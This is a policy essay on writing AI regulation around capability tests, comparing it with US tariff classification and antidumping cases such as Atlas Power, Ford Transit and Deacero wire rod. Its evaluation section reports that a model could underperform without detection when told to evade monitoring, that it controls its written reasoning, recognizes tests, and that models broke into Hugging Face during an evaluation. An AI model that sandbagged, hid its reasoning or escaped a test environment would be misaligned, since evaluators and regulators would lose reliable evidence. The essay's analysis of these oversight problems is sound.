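A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI has retired two saturated hacking tests that it once used for its High threshold, and is considering retiring the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols.

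A regulator can still apply a pass mark to a saturated test. If every new model scores 95 percent and the mark is 80, they all pass, but people may stop believing that a pass shows anything dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated. OpenAI had similar doubts about two of its biology tests but still treated Astra as High. If a statute had used the manipulation score as its test, Mythos 5.1 might have been a covered system despite Anthropic's doubts.

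Models can also score well on a test because they saw the answers, or something close to them, during training. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 percent. In one task, it could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used a different published flaw.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a new test that the company then built from 20 flaws disclosed after the end of Astra's training data. Astra scored 39.0 percent on it and Sol 11.5 percent, according to noze. Some of the drop may be due to harder flaws or different scoring, but the difference between the models is still large. A regulator would need a steady supply of such tests and would have to keep the questions secret. Companies would then find it harder to predict whether a model would pass, so they would have less fair notice than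 a published test could give them.

### Models that recognize tests

A test measures what a model can do only if the model tries. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and evaluators worry that some may deliberately do badly, which they call *sandbagging*. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform without being caught, largely in exercises where OpenAI had instructed it to evade monitoring. These results don't show that Astra tends to sandbag without such instructions.

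Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which the company considers weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's August risk report also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

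The British government's AI Security Institute also tests for sandbagging, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An outside evaluator may have less information than the developer. When the institute tested Astra on long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80 percent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing.

When a law relies on capability tests, a high score is stronger evidence that a model has a capability than a low score is that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a fully protected browser and the testers verify the result, the test has shown that the model can do this. A model that fails may lack the ability, or may have needed more time, better tools or a reason to try.

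### How companies handled unclear results

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking covers *zero-day* attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. A model reaches the threshold if, without human help, it can find such flaws and build working attacks in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches it if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

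On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. Although it had not finished its tests, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring Astra's use as an agent for risky actions. It also delayed parts of the model's development and release before concluding on September 1 that Astra met the threshold.

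The decision was based on benchmark scores and expert-led tests, including the browser attack and a similar successful attack on the core of a hardened operating system. Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven most difficult, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

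This disagreement may be partly due to method, since Irregular tested the model without internet access while OpenAI's experts gave it web access. The wording is also open to dispute. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited Irregular's results and argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. OpenAI applied the label anyway and released Astra two days later with extra safeguards. Under a law like the proposed superintelligence ban, a developer would have much more reason to dispute the meaning of "many" and "hardened", and a court would probably have to choose between rival experts.

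Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the CB-1 threshold, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the higher CB-2 threshold, which covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic released the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

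The outside reviewers agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2, but criticized the evidence. Much of it came from human experts who judged the model's advice. There may have been fewer than ten of these experts, and only three assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic had also not disclosed any independent assessment of these risks, although it had given outsiders access to a similar version of the model for other tests.

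OpenAI therefore restricted work on Astra while it was in doubt, whereas Anthropic treated its model as below the higher threshold despite some doubt. The thresholds and the evidence differed, so neither decision can be used to show that the other was wrong. In a law, the choice between these approaches could matter more than how the capability is described. A law that covered every model whose developer couldn't rule out a dangerous capability would cover more models as older tests became saturated, because fewer tests could still produce a reassuring result. If the regulator instead had to prove the capability, a developer could benefit from weak testing.

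Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of one of its system cards. A regulator can also consider all the evidence together, but a legal definition must still either cover a system or exclude it.

### When the answer arrives

Less than four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model might be Critical. Developers can test partly trained versions of a model, as OpenAI did with some of its biology tests, so they can get capability results before training ends, though not before it begins.

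By the time a model passes a hacking test, it may already be able to do damage. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A rule that required secure testing only after a model had passed a hacking test would have applied too late.

The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 partly avoided this problem because it relied on the performance a developer could reasonably expect, which the developer could estimate before training, without a test score. But the estimate would have depended largely on the planned compute and the results of earlier models, so a dangerous ability that nobody expected could still have gone unnoticed.

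### What regulators can test themselves

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a slightly higher figure, citing a Commission statement that more than 40 people work in the safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 staff across the safety and compliance units, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

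Even 40 people would be few for the 103 to 306 models that may exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, with each person handling about three to eight models. Hiring outside testers would help only partly, because qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer than the Commission's own staff, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The article also cites the organization Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission can consult a panel of 60 independent experts on classifying and evaluating models.

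Specialist staff can also run out of time. Britain's AI Security Institute could not complete its planned tests of how easily people could monitor Astra working as an agent. Those tests were not about hacking, but a regulator testing for hacking would also need long runs in a realistic environment.

A regulator could spend less by checking the developer's evidence. The reviewers of Anthropic's decision suggest giving an independent assessor all the non-public data and the chance to ask follow-up questions, as SecureBio had for an earlier Anthropic risk report. A regulator could do the same and repeat only the tests that looked weak. The Commission seems to be starting with documents. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

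This saves staff time but gives the developer more influence over the result. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Commission's AI Office is enforcing definitions that partly depend on providers' own criteria. For example, developers decide when they have tested enough, and nobody requires them to disclose that as a decision. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling providers which ones to make.

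### Comparing models with each other

Defenders of capability wording can reply that it is much easier to test whether a model matches the most advanced ones than whether it is dangerous. A regulator can give all the models the same tasks and the same budget, without knowing what score would show that a model could make a novice dangerous.

The tests of Astra partly support this. OpenAI and Irregular had different evidence on fully hardened targets, but both found that Astra was much better at hacking than Sol. Astra succeeded 86 times in Irregular's tests, compared with 34 for Sol, and broke 10 of 22 targets in an internal OpenAI test, where Sol broke one. Giving both models the same tests therefore produced a clear ranking, even where the meaning of "hardened" was open to dispute.

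The ranking was less clear in biology. SecureBio found that Astra had the highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test, but scored 61.6 percent on another biology test where Sol had scored 67.6 percent. A regulator would have to decide how to combine the tests before it could call one model more advanced. Saturation also makes comparisons harder, since two models that both score 99 percent on a test may differ greatly on more difficult tasks.

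The regulator would also need to run the tests itself or make companies use the same methods. Anthropic generally takes competitors' scores from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards may not be directly comparable with new scores, because its tests and grading change.

Comparing a new model with the best current models does not show whether any of them is dangerous. Comparing it with a model from a fixed year would at least keep the standard from rising, and SB 1047's May 2024 wording was an attempt to do this. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes that version as relying on benchmarks "commonly used" for leading models, and those benchmarks change. By 2027 the common benchmarks might be ones never run on a 2024 model, so the regulator would have to keep an old model running to find out what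 score counts as a match.

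## Tariff classification cases: how courts apply functional descriptions

People can agree on what a product does and still disagree about whether a legal description covers it. Even if every tester found that a model could break into a browser, a court might still have to decide whether the model was "able to give substantial help with hacking". Customs judges have faced this problem with circuit boards, cables and vans. In three recent cases, both sides agreed on almost all the facts, yet the rulings came four to eight years after the goods arrived.

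Court cases over tariff classification are rare. According to Law360's *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*, Customs cleared nearly 16 million imports in just over two weeks during one phase of a 2026 refund program, while a full year of lawsuits over denied protests covers only a few thousand. The three opinions can therefore show how judges reason about functional wording, but not how often that wording works without trouble.

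### Mining boards built on a graphics chip

In late 2021 Atlas Power, then the largest cryptocurrency miner in North America to use graphics chips, imported boards called the CMP 170HX from China. Miners earn digital coins by solving mathematical puzzles that confirm transactions. NVIDIA built the boards around a graphics processing unit, a chip that performs many calculations at once, but disabled the chip's graphics functions. The boards have no monitor output and work only when plugged into a computer.

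Atlas declared the boards under a code for parts and accessories of automatic data processing machines, the tariff schedule's term for computers. Goods under that code are normally duty-free (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Cryptocurrency Mining Chips Not Excluded from China Tariffs, CIT Rules*), but Chinese ones owed an additional 25 percent. In March 2022 the U.S. Trade Representative, whose office imposes these additional duties, revived some exclusions from them, including three for certain circuit boards under the code Atlas had used. Customs decided that Atlas's boards fitted none of the three, and Atlas sued.

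In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, the government argued for a different tariff code from Atlas's, which Customs had accepted both when it fixed the duty and when it denied the protest. The new code was a residual class for parts of electrical machines that the schedule doesn't cover elsewhere. All three exclusions cited the original code, so the new one would have defeated Atlas's claim regardless of what the exclusions meant. Atlas asked the court to uphold the original code because the government had objected so late. Judge Wang (2026) refused because the court has to find the correct code itself, whatever the parties argue.

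The original code applied only if the boards were parts or accessories, the machines they went into legally counted as computers, and the boards were used solely or principally with such machines. Wang looked up "part" and "accessory" in the Merriam-Webster dictionary and found that the boards could be either. Bianchi (2026), in *CIT Relies on Merriam-Webster to Classify Crypto Mining Cards as Parts*, notes that earlier cases had already tried to provide a legal framework for these words, so using a dictionary may break with past practice.

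The main dispute over the code was about Atlas's servers. The schedule defines data processing machines as those "capable of" several things, including being "freely programmed in accordance with the requirements of the user". The Federal Circuit had earlier interpreted this to mean that people can write applications for the machine and that it accepts new ones without artificial limits. The government argued that Atlas's servers failed this test because they ran a custom version of Linux that could only mine cryptocurrency.

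The government's own expert undermined that argument by testifying that Atlas could remove the operating system and install another, and that a computer with the boards attached could still run a spreadsheet. Wang concluded that the servers were freely programmable, even though Atlas had set them up only for mining. Because the boards were useless outside a computer, their principal use was with computers, and Atlas won on the tariff code.

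### The three exclusions

One exclusion covered boards "for rendering images onto computer screens", and another covered boards "to enhance the graphics performance" of computers. The exclusions also included short names in parentheses, "graphics processing modules" and "accelerator modules". Atlas argued that these names covered every board with a graphics chip and every board that speeds up a computer.

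Wang again started with dictionaries. A computing glossary defined an image as a picture, graphic or photo, and graphics as a computer's display system or the creation and manipulation of pictures. Rendering an image meant making it appear on a screen. She also applied the rule that courts should try to give effect to every word. If "graphics processing modules" covered every board with a graphics chip, the phrase "for rendering images onto computer screens" would have no effect. She therefore treated the names in parentheses as examples of the boards described, not as separate categories.

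This time the importer's expert helped the other side by explaining that NVIDIA had permanently disabled the display output and removed the 3D functions and the video engine because miners didn't need them. Atlas argued that the boards could still speed up the processing of image files and send the results back to the computer. This argument had some support, since one of Wang's definitions of graphics included manipulating pictures. But Atlas offered no evidence that anyone used the boards for graphics, and Wang found that they could not enhance a function that NVIDIA had intentionally left out.

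These two exclusions describe what a board is for, even though the Trade Representative had told companies to identify products by their physical characteristics and refused to consider requests based on actual or chief use. If the exclusions had instead required a display output, Atlas could have checked NVIDIA's product sheet, which lists none.

The remaining exclusion covered "unfinished logic boards". An engineering dictionary defined a logic board as an assembly of decision-making circuits on a printed-circuit board, and Wang agreed with Atlas that the CMP 170HX was one. Atlas said its boards were unfinished because they arrived without working firmware, the built-in software that lets a computer start them. Atlas later installed new firmware from NVIDIA on every board.

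Because Merriam-Webster defines "unfinished" as "not finished", Wang borrowed a test from the tariff schedule's general rules, under which an incomplete article counts as the complete one if it has the complete article's "essential character". She decided that, for a CMP 170HX, this meant having all its physical components and being usable for mining under the manufacturer's instructions. The boards met both conditions on arrival. NVIDIA's witness testified that Atlas had wanted the new firmware to run the boards faster than their original specifications, not to make them work. Atlas also pointed to missing driver software, but that software belonged on the server, not the board.

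Much depended on what Wang compared the boards with. The CMP 170HX lacked nothing that a complete mining board has, but it might have looked unfinished next to an ordinary graphics card built on a similar chip. Atlas did not win on that basis, however.

Atlas's goods therefore had the tariff code that the exclusions cited, but Atlas still owed the 25 percent duty. The government's fallback argument was that the exclusions applied only to goods entered on or after October 12, 2021, which would have ruled out an Atlas shipment entered on October 5. Wang did not need to rule on it. Neither side appears to have appealed. Exclusions in antidumping orders lead to similar disputes. Law360's *Fed. Circ. Says Brick Duty Lacks Definition, Offers Alternative* reports one over heat-resistant bricks.

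### Cables for telecommunications

Cyber Power's telecommunications cables, introduced in the first section, led to an argument about a preposition. The cables connect a backup battery to an optical network terminal, which converts light signals from a fiber-optic line into electrical signals for a router. The battery keeps the internet connection working during a power cut. One model has only two wires, both for power. Others have two power wires and five thinner ones for messages such as "low battery". Cyber Power said that only telecommunications companies such as Verizon bought the cables.

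Judge Claire Kelly of the U.S. Court of International Trade had to decide whether Cyber Power's cables were "of a kind used for telecommunications". Dictionaries defined telecommunications as sending information over a distance by electrical or similar signals. Kelly used the Oxford English Dictionary to distinguish cables used "for" telecommunications from cables used "in" the industry. The tariff schedule uses "for", although Cyber Power's brief misquoted it as "in". The provision did not cover the cables because their purpose was to supply power. The wires that carried messages did not change this, since they only helped the battery work.

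Courts have a standard method for finding the principal use of goods with more than one. They ask whether the imports are "commercially fungible" with the class of goods that the provision describes, which roughly means whether buyers would treat them as interchangeable. To decide, they consider seven things, called the *Carborundum factors* after a 1976 case:

- the goods' general physical characteristics
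- whether people use them in the same way as the goods that define the class
- whether that use makes economic sense
- what the final buyers expect
- the channels through which the goods are sold
- the setting of the sale, including accessories, advertising and display
- whether the trade recognizes the use

For example, judges have applied these factors to a flavoring that cooks used both in broth and as a seasoning, and to plastic sandwich bags that could hold food or small household items. The factors have no fixed weights, much like the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act.

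Both sides in Cyber Power's case argued from the factors, but Kelly found them irrelevant because everyone agreed that the cables had only one use. That agreement didn't settle the case, because Cyber Power described the use as keeping a telecommunications system running and the government described it as delivering power. Parties can therefore dispute a functional description even when they agree on what the product does.

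The government changed its position here too. Customs had originally classified the cables as telecommunications cables, which made them free of the ordinary duty, but charged the additional duty as though they were something else. In court, it argued that they belonged in the "other" class, which carries a 2.6 percent duty. Kelly agreed. But Customs had missed the 90-day deadline for correcting the code itself, so it could keep the additional duty but not collect the 2.6 percent.

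Atlas and Cyber Power both sued over an exclusion and then had to defend a tariff code that Customs had already accepted. The same could happen to an AI developer if a regulator first agreed that its product was, for example, a specialized scientific model and then argued in court that it was general-purpose.

### Vans with temporary seats

When Ford began importing its Transit Connect from Turkey in 2009, the United States charged a tariff of 2.5 percent on passenger vehicles and 25 percent on cargo vans. Every Transit Connect arrived with a second row of seats. A contractor at the port converted one version into a two-seat cargo van before delivery. The contractor removed the second-row seats, which took less than a minute, and disposed of them. It also removed the seat belts and covered the footwell with a steel panel.

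The lower rate would save $3,600 on a $16,000 van. In the redesign model from the section on legal theory, the value lost was close to zero, because the buyers never wanted rear seats. Ford paid for a cheap seat and a few minutes' work. Over time, it made the seat even cheaper by leaving out the headrests, some of the wires that supported passengers' backs, and the paint on visible metal parts.

The lower rate applied to vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". In 2017 the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled for Ford. The judge assessed the vans as imported, with working seats, and saw no need to consider how people would use them. He called Ford's approach legitimate *tariff engineering*, the practice of designing a product to qualify for a lower duty.

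The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling. In *Ford Motor Company v. United States*, Judge Wallach (2019) relied on an earlier case about the Nissan Pathfinder, in which the court had taken "designed" to mean intended or planned. The passenger heading names a type of vehicle, so it would normally cover that vehicle regardless of use, but Wallach decided that the word "designed" made the intended use relevant. *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a post on a customs law blog, calls this the decisive moment for Ford.

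Much of the van's structure still favored Ford. It had the same chassis as the Ford Focus, a passenger car, and no barrier behind the front seats. The rear interior suggested cargo use, with a bare metal floor and no vents, speakers or side airbags. Wallach also used several of the Carborundum factors, even though the heading was not a principal-use provision. Ford's brochures advertised cargo space, and its market research had found that the van had "little appeal as a personal use vehicle". Before the vans in dispute were built, Ford had hired a company to remove and discard all their rear seats.

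Even a balanced design might not have qualified as a passenger vehicle. The U.S. government's *Government Response -- Ford Motor Co. v. United States (Federal Circuit)* (2019) pointed out that a vehicle equally capable of carrying people and goods counts as a goods vehicle, because a vehicle is "principally" for people only if its passenger purpose outweighs its cargo purpose.

Ford asked for a rehearing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the request, arguing that the decision upended settled principles and created uncertainty about duties. The Federal Circuit refused in October 2019. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle allegations that it had misclassified and undervalued hundreds of thousands of vans, according to the Justice Department's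 *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*. Ford told UPI (2024) that it admitted no liability.

The case supports both sides of the argument about functional wording. Specialist judges reached opposite conclusions from the same facts, so Ford could not have been sure of the law when it imported the vans. But the functional wording also allowed the court to discount the temporary seats. If Congress had given the lower rate to any vehicle with at least four seats, Ford's scheme would probably have worked. Wallach did not decide whether the seats were "a disguise or artifice", as the government also claimed, so the limits of legitimate tariff engineering remain unclear.

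### Disabled and suppressed functions

In the Atlas case, Wang disregarded the graphics functions that NVIDIA had disabled, but she counted the general computing that Atlas's software had blocked on its servers. One explanation is that Atlas could remove the limit on the servers by changing the operating system, while the limit on the boards was permanent. The wording also differed, since the definition of a computer refers to what a machine is "capable of" and the exclusions referred to what a board was "for". The ruling therefore doesn't establish a general test for disabled functions.

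Suppose a developer trains a model that can write working attacks on web browsers, then trains it to refuse such requests and publishes its parameters. If anyone can reverse the refusal training for a few hundred dollars, the model is like Atlas's servers, and a court applying a phrase such as "capable of hacking" would probably count the ability. If the model had never learned the skill because the developer kept hacking material out of the training data, it would be more like the boards.

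A model that the developer keeps on its own computers is harder to compare with the boards. Customers can't remove the refusals, but the developer's staff can, and so could a thief who copied the parameters. Atlas's expert said the boards' graphics functions could not be restored, so Wang never had to consider a function that only the manufacturer could restore.

Legislators can settle some of this in the definition. Biden's order counted a model's dangerous abilities even if the developer had added safeguards against their use, and the superintelligence bill covers systems that someone could easily modify to have the listed capabilities. Lawyers could still dispute what "easily" means, for example if a modification took three engineers a month.

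A low test score would also be weaker evidence that a model had lost its hacking ability than the manufacturer's confirmation was that the boards had lost their graphics output. Nobody had to test how hard the graphics output was to bring back.

The Ford case concerned the reverse problem, in which the manufacturer added a working function to get a lower tariff. Suppose an AI law excluded models "principally designed for weather forecasting", and a developer added a forecasting function to its chatbot to qualify. A court following Wallach could look at the advertising, the customers and the developer's plans, and would probably reject the claim that the chatbot was excluded. If the exclusion covered any model that "can forecast the weather", the developer would have a much better case.

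### The moment of classification

Customs officials classify goods in their condition on arrival, a rule the Supreme Court described as well established in 1912. Under this rule, Atlas's board was finished because it arrived with slow but working firmware, whatever Atlas installed later. Ford relied on the same rule because its vans had rear seats at the port. Wallach accepted the rule but held that it did not prevent him from considering what Ford had planned before importing the vans. Removing the seats then counted against Ford because it confirmed the plan.

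An AI model has no moment equivalent to a product's arrival at port. Under a law, it could be classified when training ends, when the developer releases it, or whenever it changes. Suppose the law covers models that score at least 80 percent on a hacking test. A developer releases a model in January that scores 60 percent, then in March gives it web access and a program for running code, which raises its score to 85 percent. If the law counts only the score at release, it doesn't cover the model.

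A definition based on what the developer "designed" the model to do might cover it from January, but only if someone could show that the developer had already planned the March update. A contract signed in December would be good evidence, as Ford's contract with the port company was. If the developer thought of the update in February, the law would not cover the same model with the same score. Such a rule would make developers careful about what they wrote down.

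Requiring a new assessment after every significant change would be simpler. California's compute count does something similar by including the developer's later training, but adding web access uses no training operations, so it would not change the count. Legislators who wanted to cover such changes would have to mention tools in the definition and decide how large a change must be before the developer has to test again.

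The customs cases also show that a ruling can take years. Atlas got its ruling more than four years after importing its boards, and Cyber Power waited more than six. A late ruling can still help an importer, which may get a refund or import the same product again. But if a court took four years to rule on an AI model, the developer would probably have replaced that model several times by then.

### Design, use and capability

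Small differences in wording determined which evidence the judges considered. In one case Wallach discussed, an importer claimed its bicycles were "not designed for use with" wide tires because it had shipped them with narrow ones. The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because the bicycles could take either width. The word "not" limited the provision to bicycles unsuitable for wide tires, so the importer's intentions didn't help its case.

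The table applies similar wording to an invented chatbot. The chatbot can write working attacks, and users can easily remove its refusals, but only one request in 10,000 relates to hacking.

| Tariff wording | What the judges looked at | Result | Similar wording about hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capable of" being freely programmed | Whether the user could change the operating system | The servers qualified | Probably covers the chatbot |
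| "For rendering images" | Dictionary meanings and which functions NVIDIA had disabled | The boards did not qualify | Unclear |
| "Of a kind used for telecommunications" | The purpose that the cables served | The cables did not qualify | Does not cover the chatbot |
| "Principally designed for the transport of persons" | Physical features, advertising and plans | The vans did not qualify | Does not cover the chatbot |
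| "Not designed for use with" wide tires | Whether the bicycles could take them | The bicycles did not qualify | An exclusion for models "not designed for hacking" probably would not help the chatbot |

The second row is unclear because the boards could not render images at all. Wang therefore did not have to decide whether a board that could render images, but that everyone bought for mining, was "for" rendering them. If a legislator wrote "models for hacking", a court would have to decide whether the chatbot was "for" hacking.

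A principal-use test would clearly miss the chatbot. Even if 50,000 of its 500 million daily requests concerned hacking, that would be only 0.01% of its use. Most of the Carborundum factors would also favor the developer, since it would advertise the chatbot for office work and sell it to people who expected to use it for that. Actual use can still be evidence of capability. If criminals regularly used the chatbot to break into companies, the developer could hardly deny that it was capable of hacking.

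Capability wording would cover the chatbot, but it might also cover many weaker models. The tariff phrase "freely programmed" describes almost any general-purpose computer, which is fine because the tariff code is meant to cover computers. But an AI law has to specify how much ability is enough, since almost any language model can explain what a computer virus is. In the three customs cases, judges needed to know only that the boards had no graphics functions, that the cables supplied power and that Ford planned to throw away the seats. They did not have to measure how well a product performed. A court applying a phrase like "substantial help with hacking" would need test results and an agreed pass mark to decide whether the chatbot's help was substantial.

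## Antidumping cases: numeric limits, named exclusions and tariff codes

The judges in the Atlas, Cyber Power and Ford cases had to work out what products were for. Antidumping orders often describe goods by physical features instead, such as diameter or chemical composition. When a manufacturer changes those features to avoid a duty, its American competitors may ask the Department of Commerce to apply the duty anyway.

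### How Commerce interprets a scope

When someone asks whether an order covers a product, Commerce consults its sources in a fixed sequence, which Judge Stoll (2025), in *Valeo North America, Inc. v. United States*, sets out:

1. Commerce reads the wording of the scope. If the meaning is clear, the inquiry ends there.
2. If the wording is ambiguous, Commerce looks at the history of the order, meaning the petition, the investigation, its own earlier rulings and the USITC's findings.
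3. If the history doesn't settle the question, Commerce considers the product's physical characteristics, what buyers expect of it, how they use it, and how companies sell and advertise it.

The considerations in the last step are much like the Carborundum factors. The current regulation also lets Commerce consult other materials about the order's meaning, but the history normally prevails if the two conflict, according to Judge Baker in *Fedmet Resources Corporation v. United States* (2024).

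The step at which Commerce stops can determine who wins. The history helps the importer if the American producers once told the government they didn't want duties on the product, but a physical comparison helps the producers if the product is nearly identical to the covered goods.

Valeo's case went through all three steps. An order on Chinese aluminum sheet covered "3XXX-series" alloys "as designated by the Aluminum Association", a private body that publishes a numbering system. Valeo's sheet contained manganese, the main added metal in that series, but nobody had registered its alloy with the association. Valeo argued that an unregistered alloy had no designation, so the parties disputed the meaning of "designated" even though the drafters had used a technical code to make the order precise. Stoll found the phrase ambiguous because the association's own publication uses "designated" and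 "registered" in different ways. Commerce had gone on to compare the products, and Valeo lost, nearly four years after Commerce's first ruling.

### Wire rod below the 5.00 mm limit

Wire rod is coiled round steel that factories make into wire. In 2001 American producers petitioned for duties on rod from Mexico and several other countries, and proposed a minimum diameter of 5.00 mm. That figure was plausible because the smallest size in the usual industry standard was 5.5 mm, with a tolerance of 0.40 mm either way, so a standard rod could be as thin as 5.1 mm. Commerce adopted the limit in October 2002. Deacero, a Mexican manufacturer, had to pay a duty of 20.11 percent.

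Deacero then invested in making rod with a diameter of 4.75 mm, a quarter of a millimeter below the limit, and shipped it to the United States. It avoided $201 in duty on every $1,000 worth of rod.

In February 2011 two groups of American producers asked Commerce to act. Commerce readily decided that the limit referred to the rod's actual diameter, so the order did not literally cover Deacero's product. As defenders of numeric limits say, the limit was easy to check, since anyone with a measuring instrument could tell whether the rod fell within it. The parties spent the next five years arguing about whether the limit should determine what the order covered.

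Congress had given Commerce a way around it in 1988. Commerce had earlier decided that an order on portable electric typewriters from Japan did not cover typewriters with a calculator or a memory. Congress responded with an *anti-circumvention rule*, section 1677j of Title 19, which lets Commerce extend an order to some products outside its literal terms:

- products that a company finishes in the United States from foreign parts
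- products that a company finishes in another foreign country
- products "altered in form or appearance in minor respects"
- products developed later that the order would have included

Deacero has also faced the provision on finishing goods in the United States. In 2023 Commerce began investigating Mexican steel wire thinner than 4.50 mm that companies twist into strand after it arrives, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade.

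For the 4.75 mm rod, Commerce ruled out the provision on later-developed products because Kawasaki Steel in Japan had since 1998 run a mill that could roll rod as thin as 4.2 mm. It relied on the provision on minor alterations instead. The statute doesn't define "minor", so Commerce uses five factors from a 1987 Senate report: the product's overall characteristics, users' expectations, its use, its marketing, and the cost of the change relative to the product's value. Commerce found no meaningful difference between Deacero's rod and covered rod except the diameter, and in October 2012 it extended the duty to rod between 4.75 and 5.00 mm.

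Deacero sued, and the answer changed several times.

| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | Commerce | Duty applies |
| September 2013 | Court of International Trade | Sent back to Commerce |
| January 2014 | Commerce, under protest | Duty does not apply |
| August 2014 | Court of International Trade | Sent back for better reasons |
| December 2014 | Court of International Trade | Duty does not apply |
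| 2016 | Federal Circuit | Duty applies |

Deacero argued that a product could not be an "altered" version of covered rod if it had existed before the order and the petitioners had left it out. In *Deacero S.A. de C.V. v. United States*, Judge Goldberg (2013) refused to make that a general rule but agreed that Commerce had gone too far in this case. The petitioners had chosen diameter to define the goods, and thinner rod was already on the market, so he concluded that they had left it out on purpose and that a change to the feature that defined the order could not be minor.

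The Federal Circuit disagreed. In *Deacero S.A. de C.V. v. United States*, Judge Reyna (2016) pointed out that the rule on minor alterations is meant to cover products outside an order's literal terms. If a range of 5.00 to 19.00 mm excluded everything else for this purpose, the rule could never apply. He also gave little weight to the Japanese rod, because Japan was not under investigation and the thinnest rod made in the countries under investigation had been 5.5 mm.

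The decision makes a numeric limit harder to exploit but less certain, because it doesn't specify how much thinner a rod must be before the change stops being minor. Commerce's finding covered rod down to 4.75 mm, so a manufacturer of 4.6 mm rod would presumably need a new finding.

That uncertainty can make a redesign unprofitable. Suppose a manufacturer ships $10 million of rod a year, on which the duty would be about $2 million, and making the rod thinner would cost an extra $1.2 million. If the limit is certain, the manufacturer gains $800,000 by redesigning. If there is a 50 percent chance that Commerce will extend the order, the expected saving in duty falls to $1 million, which is less than the redesign would cost. In the model from the section on legal theory, the anti-circumvention rule raises *q*, the chance that the law will still cover the redesigned product.

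### Pipe that the order expressly excluded

American pipe producers had tried to use the same rule in the 1990s and lost, because their order contained an exclusion. In 1991 they petitioned for duties on standard pipe, which carries water and gas at low pressure in buildings. Line pipe, which oil and gas companies use, costs more to make. Some pipe meets the specifications for both, so Commerce asked the petitioners whether the investigation should include it. They answered that it should only if the pipe entered the country under the tariff numbers for standard pipe.

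Commerce wrote the order accordingly. It excluded line pipe, and it also excluded pipe certified for both uses if that pipe entered as line pipe "of a kind used for oil or gas pipelines". Six months after the order, the producers complained that foreign companies were selling such pipe for ordinary plumbing and heating.

In *Wheatland Tube Company v. United States*, Chief Judge Mayer (1998) held that the exclusion applied regardless of how buyers used the pipe. The phrase "of a kind used for" refers to the principal use of a class of goods, as it does in tariff law. The order therefore did not cover the pipe, even though it could serve as standard pipe and some buyers apparently used it that way.

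The rule on minor alterations didn't help the producers either, because applying it would make the order both exclude and include the same pipe. Mayer also said the petitioners could not enforce the order under a broader definition than the one they had used to get it. They had said they weren't asking for duties on line pipe, so the USITC had never examined whether imports of it harmed American producers.

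A third case, *Nippon Steel*, seems at first to contradict this. An order covered Japanese carbon steel but not alloy steel, which the tariff schedule defined to include any steel with at least 0.0008 percent boron, or 8 grams per metric ton. Japanese producers began adding boron. In 2000 the Federal Circuit let Commerce investigate whether that was a minor alteration, even though the added boron put the steel outside the order's definition.

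The judges in Deacero's case reconciled these decisions differently. In December 2014 the U.S. Court of International Trade read *Wheatland* as protecting any product that Commerce knew was on the market and left out anyway, whether by a number or a separate sentence. The court thought a sentence excluding rod thinner than 5.00 mm would have been redundant because the range already left it out. But Reyna relied on the absence of an explicit exclusion. After his decision, "5.00 mm or more" and "5.00 mm or more, excluding anything thinner" have the same literal meaning but could have different legal effects, because the second might block the rule on minor alterations. Importers would want the extra words, but the scope is proposed by American producers, who have an incentive to leave them out.

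### Bricks with a name but no cut-off

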